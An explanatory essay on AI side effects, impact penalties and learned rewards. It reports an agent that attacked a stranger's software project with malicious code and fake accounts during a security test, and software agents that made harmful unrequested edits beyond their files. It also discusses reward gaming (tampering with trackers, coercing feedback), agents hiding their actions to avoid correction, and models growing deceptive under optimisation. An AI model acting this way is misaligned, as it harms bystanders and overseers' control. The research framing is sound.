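The choice of baseline affects how the agent treats other people. With the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, the agent is also penalised for changes other people make. If the neighbour burns her own firewood on a cold evening, each log takes the world further from its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting out her fire.

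Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they tested for it in a gridworld with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In a second gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects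 the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

A stepwise baseline compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then pays for each effect once, when it causes it, and saves nothing by putting the vase back. The results with discounted reachability were:

| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
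|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent get back? | Stepwise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that gave the best hidden score in each world, so the table shows what impact penalties can do at a well-chosen strength. A designer who could measure the hidden score would need an impact penalty less.

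The stepwise baseline also has problems. In an example from "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks", an agent opens the front door on its way to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty can account for this by predicting what will happen after each action, but then the agent is penalized for opening the door, and closing it does not offset the penalty. The paper therefore recommends comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

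The inaction baseline also led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. In both cases, the agent undoes an effect it has caused. The inaction baseline encourages this each time, while the stepwise baseline never does. Neither baseline treats the two cases differently, because that requires knowing that people want the vase in one piece.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would be worse.

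"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" also defines interference formally. Set the reward for the task itself to zero, so that the agent has no reason to do anything but earn the extra reward. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy. To remove the incentive, the extra reward counts each future task only as far as the agent could also have achieved it after following the baseline policy. When nothing happens at random, this means replacing $V_i^*(s)$ with

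$$\min\bigl(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\bigr)$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state. The paper proves that no incentive to interfere remains in such environments. In the sushi world, an agent without this correction interfered every time and an agent with it never did.

### From gridworlds to larger environments

Exact relative reachability requires tracking whether the agent can get from every state to every other. The future-task method also needs a lot of computation, and its exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. With a neural-network approximation, the agent still left about one box per episode in an irreversible position, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

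Attainable utility preservation can work with far less computation. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty strength while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. It also replaces the auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, as with the multiplier that rises when harm exceeds a limit.

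### Welcome changes and other people's abilities

Amodei and colleagues remark that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, which is an objection to impact penalties in general. Suppose the agent burns a fallen tree that was blocking the neighbour's door. Everyone is pleased, but relative reachability counts this as damage because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the tree exists. Attainable utility preservation may penalise the agent for mending a roof, because a sound roof changes what it could achieve under its made-up goals.

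The penalties also don't depend on how much people lose. In the forest example, $d_{\text{RR}}$ is 0.4 whether the shelter is worth 5 logs to the neighbour or 5 million, and whether or not anyone lives in it. If the agent can rebuild the shelter, the undiscounted penalty is zero, even if it never does and the neighbour spends the winter outdoors. The penalties measure what the agent can still do, which is only a rough guide to what the neighbour can do.

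Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested how much this matters in four kitchen tasks. They compared their expected score with a version in which the agent imagines doing the next task itself, as in the future-task method, but without a baseline. The entries show how many extra steps the first agent took and how many the next agent then needed:

| Task | Own reward only | Imagines itself next | Considers the next agent |
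|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, next agent cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, next agent cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, an agent rewarded only for its current task leaves the fridge open and spoils the food. Including its own next meal in the reward is enough to make it close the door. In the peanut task, the second agent, unlike the first, has an allergy, so it can't use a kitchen that is clean enough for the first. In the salt task, a tall agent puts the salt on a high shelf, and a shorter agent needs an extra step to reach it. In the cookie task, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps. A penalty for changing the kitchen would give it no reason to do that.

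The considerate agent did best because the experimenters told it about the allergy and the height. With the wrong information, it could just as easily have helped the wrong person.

### Smashing a vat to save a child

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines an impact penalty with concern for others. Its test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vats next to it, which sometimes clears a shorter path. In some layouts, a person is trapped in a vat.

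As in attainable utility preservation, the agent learns Q-values for $N$ random reward functions. It pays a penalty when an action lowers these values on average compared with doing nothing, which is the action $\varnothing$. To estimate the effect on the trapped person, it applies the same Q-values to that person's position:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s, a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}}, \varnothing) \bigr)$$

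The agent can learn that being trapped is bad because it gets stuck itself if it walks into a vat. Tong and colleagues trained it with and without each term:

| Layout and outcome | Own reward | With impact penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the route: vats left whole | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat off the route: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

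With only the impact penalty, the agent leaves a trapped person inside a vat because smashing the vat is irreversible. With only the empathy term, it rescues the person but has no reason to spare empty vats. With both terms, the agent smashes a vat when somebody is trapped inside and otherwise walks round it. Empathic DQN did worse in these tests, smashing vats to save time and rescuing people only when they were close to its route.

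Because the reward functions are random, the agent avoids the main weakness of Empathic DQN, which was assuming that other people share its task. It still assumes that a position that would limit its own options is bad for anyone. That assumption is safe for a child in a water vat, but the agent would also rescue a person who had climbed into an empty vat to hide.

### Favours at a third party's expense

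Language-model agents can understand a written description of harm, so a designer can try putting the penalty in their instructions. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested this with pairs of software agents working on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each agent could edit only its own files. One needed a change to a file that belonged to the other and was supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped responding. The other agent often made the change as a favour, although nobody had told it to help and it earned nothing for doing so.

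Some of these favours broke services that belonged to teams who were not present. In one case, an agent needed to fetch up to 1,000 items at a time, but the shared limit was 100. Its partner raised the limit for everyone, although it could have added a separate setting for that agent. The experimenters had checked that every harmful change had a harmless alternative that would also have worked.

In the penalty condition, the instructions said that both agents would lose 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. The agents also saw a running record of their losses. This was not reinforcement learning, since the model's weights stayed the same throughout. Choudhury and colleagues ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using 20 sequences of 10 tasks for each condition:

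| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| List of failures and edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| List with the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages, with 200 tasks per condition. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it. The counts are more encouraging, because harmful favours halved while harmless ones rose by 20. Still, some agents became too cautious. In one pair of matched runs, the agent without the penalty made a harmless change for its partner, while the agent with the penalty approved the same change but never made it.

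The other two conditions deducted no points for harm and only told the agents what had broken on the previous task. This information reduced the share of harmful favours about as much as the penalty did, and the agents helped each other more often. The penalty also came with information, because the record showed how many tests had failed. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of losing points from the effect of learning about the damage. Half of the harmful favours continued under the penalty. The agents could not run the absent teams' tests before making a change, so they may often have failed to foresee the damage.

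### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Every reward that includes other people depends on a list of who they are. The garden owner's 20-point loss had no effect on the agent's route when her coefficient was 0, and the absent software teams counted only after the experimenters wrote them into the instructions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want the list to include things like waterways and the climate, but somebody would have to write value functions for them.

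The designer also has to put everyone's welfare on a common scale. In the factory example, if the second agent's return were recorded in tenths of a point, −33 would become −330, and the coefficients at which the first agent changes its behaviour would fall from 1/90 and 1 to 1/900 and 1/10. An agent with a coefficient of 0.5 would then let the other agent go first instead of returning the key on its way out, even though only the units had changed.

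If the western neighbour's figures in the shared axe example were three times as high, both choices would be reversed. Leaving the axe by the western house would have the higher expected score, and leaving it by the eastern house would have the higher worst-case score. If 100 logs were instead added to each of her original figures, the eastern house would still have the higher expected score, but the worst-case choice would change. To add up people's returns, the designer has to know how a gain for one person compares with a gain for another. Finding out who is worst off also requires knowing how their overall levels compare.

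Putting the axe back where it was remains best under the no-worse score, whatever scale each person's returns are on, because it leaves nobody worse off. But when every plan hurts somebody, the designer has to compare different people's losses under this score too. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the caring coefficients to correct for differences in scale, but acknowledge that the right values may be hard to find.

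Impact penalties compare states instead of people, so their size depends on how the designer describes the world. In the forest example, four of the ten states have a standing shelter. If the designer also records whether the shelter's door is open or shut, those four states become eight, and the total becomes fourteen. The penalty for pulling the shelter down then rises from 0.4 to 0.57, although the neighbour's loss is the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, but this again requires knowing what people want.

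Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of how to get these value functions, but they suggest that a designer might watch the environment, run simulations or ask large numbers of people. They warn that an agent with inaccurate value functions may do active harm. For example, an agent that wrongly believed the neighbour wanted a clear view of the lake could pull down her shelter to help her.

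## Can the reward be learned from people, and can the agent game it?

Nobody can write down everything that matters to others, so some researchers want the agent to infer what its reward function leaves out. It might infer this from the reward function itself, if it knows which situations the designer had in mind, or it might ask people what they want or learn from their ratings.

### The written reward as evidence

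*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for grass and dirt, and it works well on both. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered, and drives into it because the reward function doesn't penalize lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. In their model, each route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really wants and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. The robot assumes that she tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in that environment:

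$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible $w^*$. An exact calculation is impractical, so one approximation treats the written reward as if Alice had given $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour.

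Suppose the designer of the wood-gathering agent wrote "1 point per log" while thinking of a forest without shelters. The weight she would give to a ruined shelter could be −500, 0 or 500, since all three lead to the same behaviour in that forest. If the agent considers them equally likely, their average is 0, so an agent that maximises average reward still takes Plan B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent judge each plan by the worst weights in a sample of plausible ones:

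$$\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Plan B now scores −399 and Plan A still scores 100, so the agent leaves the shelter alone.

They tested the method in a gridworld where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When a robot using the method could tell the terrains apart, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that maximised the written reward often drove through it. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings, without a label for lava. The method still worked if Alice's reward was a direct function of the readings. All the robots did much worse if a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

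The robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. Likewise, an agent might refuse to mend the neighbour's roof if its designer had never thought about roofs.

The method can also backfire if the designer forgets a neighbour who was there all along. Suppose the forest she had in mind contained a shelter with one usable log, but she forgot to mention it. The agent considers two rewards she could have written: logs alone, or logs minus 500 per ruined shelter. It starts with a 50% belief that she cares about shelters. With $\beta = 0.01$, a designer who cared would have written the logs-only reward 0.7% of the time, and one who didn't care would have written it about half the time. The agent therefore treats her oversight as deliberate and concludes that the chance she cares is only 1.3%. Hadfield-Menell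 and colleagues say that their model of designers' errors is simple and that they want to allow for systematic mistakes.

### Asking before acting

They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key. In a model called an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

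Suppose the robot finds a shelter with one usable log, and there is a probability $p$ that somebody lives there. The person it works for would value pulling down an abandoned shelter at 1 and an inhabited one at −499. The robot can go ahead, leave the shelter alone, or ask first at a cost of $c$:

| Choice | Expected value | With $p$ = 10%, $c$ = 0.2 | With $p$ = 0.1%, $c$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
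| Pull it down | $1 - 500p$ | −49 | 0.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | $1 - p - c$ | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Asking is best in both cases. The coffee robot has a similar reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something is wrong. But a robot that is certain the shelter is empty gains nothing by asking.

In this model, the robot also gains nothing by forcing the person to say yes, because the answer is only evidence about the reward and a forced answer is worthless as evidence. An agent that earns a point for every yes would gain by forcing one. However, somebody has to program the robot's assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. If it assumes that people always complain when they are hurt, it will take the neighbour's silence for consent. The neighbour's welfare also matters to the robot only as far as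 the person giving the answers cares about it.

### Learning from ratings

When developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons, they commonly assume that the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 90% of raters prefer Plan A, the formula puts its reward 2.2 points above Plan B's. But raters can only judge what they see. Suppose that 60% of raters who see only the woodpiles prefer Plan B because its pile is bigger, but only 10% of those who also see the ruined shelter prefer it. If a share $q$ of the comparisons show the shelter, Plan B wins $0.6 - 0.5q$ of them all. The learned reward favours Plan B when fewer than a fifth of the comparisons show the shelter. A learned reward can leave out harm that raters rarely see, just as a written reward can.

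Learning from what people do has similar problems. Boeglin (2026) points out in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that social media programs choose posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention. He cites studies suggesting that people with drinking or gambling problems are more likely to see content about alcohol or gambling. What people click on is a poor guide to their own interests, let alone other people's.

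### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, profits or energy use. Some of these measurements would come from people. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a user reports whether a cake was tasty, how tired they are after exercise or how much their head hurts.

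A neural network would combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data could guide a lot of independent learning in this way, and that the feedback could help correct mistakes in the reward.

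Silver said on a podcast that the system in the paper clip thought experiment would change course as soon as its paper clips began to upset people, if it understood their distress signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, he and Sutton also think that agents embedded in the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical studies would hold back reckless progress.

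This plan is attractive because nobody has to list shelters, crops and sleep in advance. Any harm that upsets the people giving feedback can lower the reward.

### Rewarding the measurement

Steven Byrnes objects that the agent earns its reward for the measurement, whatever happens to the thing it is supposed to measure. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes how a capable agent could exploit such rewards:

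| Reward | How the agent could raise it |
|---|---|
| Steps on a wearable tracker | Attach the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Hours of sleep | Drug the user |
| Spanish exam results | Bribe or threaten the examiner |
| Positive feedback | Force the user to give it |
| Fewer signs of distress | Change people so that they show less distress |

If the neighbour could reduce the wood-gathering agent's points by filing a complaint, the agent might take her phone away first, just as it might block her path to the woodpile to stop her from retaliating.

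Byrnes thinks that letting feedback adjust the reward doesn't solve the problem. If the network chooses among combinations of 100 measurements and every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, no choice is safe. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the feedback itself is the real reward, the agent gains by controlling the feedback.

Byrnes's examples require an agent that can coerce people and has enough time to benefit from doing so. A fitness program that can only suggest workouts cannot force anyone to exercise, though it might still mislead its users. He agrees that rewarding the agent only for the next hour's results might help, but says this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He notes that other researchers at DeepMind, where Silver worked, had studied a method that discourages plans people don't understand. Silver and Sutton count such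 plans as a benefit.

A learning agent might also never want the highest possible score. Byrnes observes that many people avoid addictive drugs, even though they would find them highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Similarly, an agent that had come to value the user's health might refuse to tamper with the tracker, though it might also resist correction.

### Would the agent care?

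Silver's answer to the paper clip problem relies on the agent understanding distress. Byrnes replies that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. If you see a man queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream, but you have no new reason to join the queue unless you like ice cream too. Byrnes argues that most people feel some pull to copy or help others, but only because they have social instincts that an artificial agent would lack. As in his argument about ruthlessness, he expects the agent to cooperate only while cooperating benefits it.

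Silver and Sutton's plan also depends on correcting the reward in time. Developers already do something similar when they switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work well for a while and lead to profitable products. It would fail once an agent could foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it was doing.

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AIs that "don't even exist yet" or something people project onto them. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves reason about algorithms to predict what future agents will be able to do, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to what those agents will want. This is a fair defence of his method, but it doesn't establish his conclusion.

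One commenter suggested that gaming the reward would hold back the agents' abilities too. If agents learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, companies will have to fix the problem before they can build anything more capable. Byrnes proposes a simple way round this, which is to give somebody a reward button and tell them to press it only when they are sure of the result. For example, they might wait until a billion dollars has been in the bank for some time and they have checked where it came from. He thinks this would get profitable work out of an agent until it became able to seize the button, but not trustworthy safety research, because bad arguments can convince people. The commenter was more optimistic, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

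The button has the same weakness as the woodpile comparisons. Harm to a stranger affects the reward only if the person with the button finds out about it and minds.

### What human instincts might show

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of "reward function design" to find out which reward functions, if any, would produce highly capable agents that are not ruthless. He suggested studying human social instincts because, in his view, the brain also learns from rewards, such as food and the absence of pain.

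Byrnes thinks an important difference is that most artificial reward functions depend only on outward behaviour and its results, so a penalty for stealing is the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. Human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. Someone who believes a distant friend is suffering feels bad without seeing or hearing anything. Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders. If the fear came only from seeing the spider, people could end it by closing their eyes.

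An agent with a reward of this kind would gain less by taking the neighbour's phone, because it would still believe that she was out in the rain. But to build such an agent, designers would need a program to reliably detect that belief inside it. People look away from suffering when they can, so even the human version of this reward can be gamed.

A commenter asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day, if admiration is so rewarding. Byrnes tentatively answers that praise from someone who will approve of anything soon stops feeling important. He also warns that if these instincts are copied into an AI's reward, the AI might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans.

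### Who speaks for the neighbour?

The neighbour neither designed the agent nor uses it, and nobody has asked her to rate it. If the agent learns only from the people who burn the wood, their satisfaction may rise with every log. Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* argues that making an AI more faithful to a few people can make it more dangerous to everyone else, partly because some users want to harm others.

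One remedy is to give bystanders a way to report harm. The software agents that Choudhury and colleagues tested did less damage once they had information about what they had broken, which suggests that some harm comes from missing information that bystanders could supply. This result doesn't establish whether a learned reward would have the same effect.

Including everybody raises harder questions about whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Nay points out that democracies already have a procedure for this, lawmaking. He proposes that AI agents learn from public law what they should not do to other people. Legislators can lose their jobs if they misjudge public opinion, and they can revise the law as opinions change. A company that chose an ethical theory for its AI would have no comparable way to get the public's agreement.

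Boeglin argues that an AI agent could learn the same limits as a lawyer or other agent, who must put a client's interests first but has no duty to commit a crime for them. Courts have also decided what counts as reasonable behaviour in a vast number of cases. If an instruction to carry a box across an office implies doing so reasonably, the robot has to go around the vase even though nobody mentioned it. Boeglin adds that lawyers agree about what is legal much more often than people agree about what is ethical, which should make the law easier to learn.

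He also suggests that designers borrow penalties from the courts. Disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up what they gained. The wood-gathering agent would lose the extra log, leaving Plans A and B tied at 100. Punitive damages would take more than the extra log and make Plan A the better choice. But if the training program detects only one ruined shelter in ten, disgorgement takes an average of 0.1 logs from the agent, so Plan B is worth 100.9, and only a fine of more than 10 logs would deter it. A fine equal to the neighbour's whole loss of 500 logs would be more than enough, unless the agent learned to avoid detection.

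### Where the law falls short

The law doesn't protect everyone equally. If the neighbour owns her land, the law probably forbids anyone to pull down her shelter, but if she is camping on someone else's, it may allow the landowner to remove it. Nay acknowledges that law reflects the distribution of political power. Boeglin acknowledges that some countries embrace discrimination, but replies that people should reform bad laws for everyone instead of giving AI separate rules.

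Many harms are also legal. An agent that leaves a shared axe where its neighbours can hardly reach it may break no law. Boeglin accepts that law is much clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do. He suggests that developers add their own ethical commitments, or that an agent defer to its user where no law applies. Deferring to the user would again leave the neighbours without a say.

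The United States has hundreds of thousands of laws and regulations, and nobody can obey them all. Boeglin therefore suggests that an AI could focus on laws that carry meaningful penalties and are regularly enforced. This is practical, but it would give the least protection to people whose rights are seldom enforced, such as a neighbour too poor to sue.

Legal knowledge does not remove Byrnes's objection either. An agent can know that the neighbour has a right to her shelter without caring about that right. If it is rewarded for lawful behaviour, some person or program has to judge what is lawful, and the agent may learn to mislead the judge. It could also gain from a change in the law, since it would no longer be penalised for demolition if demolition became legal. Nay wants only humans to make law, and warns that AI must not be allowed to corrupt the process.

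## How have agents trained or told to score highly treated other people?

Byrnes's claim that an agent can know about a harm without caring about it is a prediction about behaviour, and several experiments bear on it. Some train agents with a reward, which changes the policy itself. Others give a finished model an instructed goal, such as an order to retrieve a file, which it reads as text while it works. Its weights stay the same whether or not it succeeds. When a game-playing agent hurts people for points, its designer can read the reward function and see what it left out. The cause is harder to identify when a language model hurts people while following an instruction, because it might be the instruction, a habit from an earlier training reward or something the model learned from human text.

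### Agents trained for game points

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, for measuring how agents treat other characters. In each scene, the agent reads a description and picks an action from a list. It can earn points as it plays, while separate labels record whether its actions deceive, rob, injure or kill anyone, or leave other characters worse off. Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise reward behaved in Machiavellian ways and sought power.

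Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to test ways of restraining such agents. Their basic agent learned each game by Q-learning, with the game's score as its only reward. They compared it with an agent that chose actions at random, whose harm they set at 100:

| Agent | Points | Harm to other characters | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
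| Trained for points | 29.7 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Trained for points, then half steered | 15.6 | 102 | 101 |
| Trained for points, then fully steered | 11.9 | 96 | 50 |
| Language model told what to achieve | 12.8 | 98 | 81 |
| The same model, also told to be ethical | 12.4 | 101 | 77 |

The agent trained for points earned about two and a half times as many as the random agent and did 77% more harm. The random agent had no aims, so its harm is a rough baseline for how often a player hurts somebody in these games without trying to. The trained agent's additional harm is what we would expect from the wood-gathering argument, because its reward left other people out.

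Harm is measured by counting the scenes in which the agent makes others worse off, so an insult counts as much as a massacre. The count also covers a whole playthrough, and an agent that gets further in a game has more opportunities to hurt people. Per point earned, the trained agent did 29% less harm than the random one, so the figures don't show that it preferred harmful ways of earning points to harmless ones. The 77% may not hold for the other games, because Mujtaba and colleagues picked the ten that covered the most kinds of unethical behaviour.

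In the last two rows of the table, the goal was given as an instruction. The language model, Llama 2 7B, had no training on the games and worked from a prompt that listed the achievements to aim for. It did no more harm than the random agent but scored hardly any better, so the result is little evidence of how a capable model would behave if told to win.

### A penalty in training or a hand on the wheel

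The agent in the third row of the table comes from Pan and colleagues, who gave it what they called an artificial conscience. A second program reads each possible action and predicts how harmful it is. If the prediction $f(s, a)$ is above a threshold $c$, the training program subtracts a fixed price $w$ from the action's Q-value:

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - w \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,f(s, a) > c\,]$$

The last factor is 1 when the prediction is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is much like subtracting points for a ruined shelter, except that a program has to recognise the shelter.

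The penalty removed 92% of the extra harm that came with training for points, and the agent kept 93% of its score. As with the neighbour's shelter, the agent therefore gained little from much of the harm it did in these games and could do nearly as well without it. A designer who saw only the points would have had almost no reason to suspect that the agent could play far less harmfully.

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted a method that works on an agent after training, since retraining takes several hours for each agent and game. They trained classifiers to recognise unethical actions, with an average accuracy of 89%, and mixed the classifiers' preferences into the agent's choices:

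$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{RL}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

Here $P_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the trained agent would choose the action, $P_{\text{classifier}}$ is higher for actions that look harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. "Half steered" in the table means $\alpha = 0.5$, and "fully steered" means $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the wood-gathering agent would choose Plan B 73% of the time, as the softmax agent did, and the classifier gives Plan B a probability of 5%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the steered agent pulls down the shelter 39% of the time. If the shelter held 700 logs, the agent would choose Plan B almost always without steering, but only 52.5% of the time with it. Steering therefore limits the probability of harm however much the agent stands to gain, which no fixed penalty for harm can do. In this case, though, the agent would still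 pull down the neighbour's shelter more than half the time.

Half steering brought harm down to about the random agent's level, but the agent lost 47% of its points, compared with 7% under the penalty. The loss was larger because the half-steering formula has the same effect as tossing a coin before each action and letting the classifier choose on heads. The classifier doesn't distinguish harmless actions that earn points from harmless ones that earn nothing, so the agent wastes many of its turns. An agent that learns with the penalty can look for routes that are harmless and also earn points.

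Steering did better than the penalty on particular kinds of harm. Mujtaba and colleagues steered separate agents away from different kinds of harm, and the agent fully steered away from killing killed half as often as the random agent. The penalty had only brought killing back to the random level. However, the fully steered agent no longer used anything it had learned about scoring, so it earned fewer points. An operator can also reverse the method to steer an agent towards harm, even if the agent had learned to avoid it.

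### Models trained to please an audience

In the games, the characters who got hurt had no part in awarding the points. El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studied a case where the people at risk also decide the score. They optimised language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users, then measured what else had changed:

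| Setting | Gain | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The percentages for sales, votes and engagement measure what the audience does, while those for deception and disinformation measure what the model writes. Because the units differ, dividing one by the other doesn't show that each extra 1% of engagement comes with 25% more disinformation.

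The percentages could also be relative to different starting points. If disinformation is measured as a share of posts, it cannot rise by 188.6 percentage points, so this figure must mean that the share grew to 2.886 times its original size. That could be a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 30% to 87%. A 4.9% gain in vote share is also ambiguous. A candidate who started with half the votes would end up with 54.9% if the gain is in percentage points and 52.5% if it is relative.

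The figures do support the direction of the change. In all three settings, the models became more deceptive as they became more successful, despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. The training reward conflicted with those instructions. The comparison is between models before and after optimisation, so the result concerns the effect of optimisation.

The customers resemble the raters who saw only the woodpiles. A customer who believes a false claim buys the product, so deception raises the score. In a real market, disappointed customers might complain or shop elsewhere, which could make lying less profitable. That would protect customers who find out in time, but it would do less for people harmed by a false post they never read. Populist rhetoric is also a doubtful measure of harm, since some voters would welcome it.

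El and Zou expect competition to create a race to the bottom. Hendrycks makes a similar argument about wood companies that copy whichever agents collect the most logs, but in El and Zou's account each round of optimisation changes the model itself.

### A security test on the live internet

In July 2026, a model attacked a stranger's software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. The only goal the institute had given its models was an instruction to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, as was then usual in the institute's tests, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

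UK AISI ran the task 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the maintainer never accepted the code, and the model kept trying until it used up its token allowance.

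Mythos 5 first tried to complete the task by permitted means and attacked the maintainer only after those failed. An agent that wanted to hurt software developers would have had no reason to try harmless methods first, so the order of events is more consistent with indifference than with malice.

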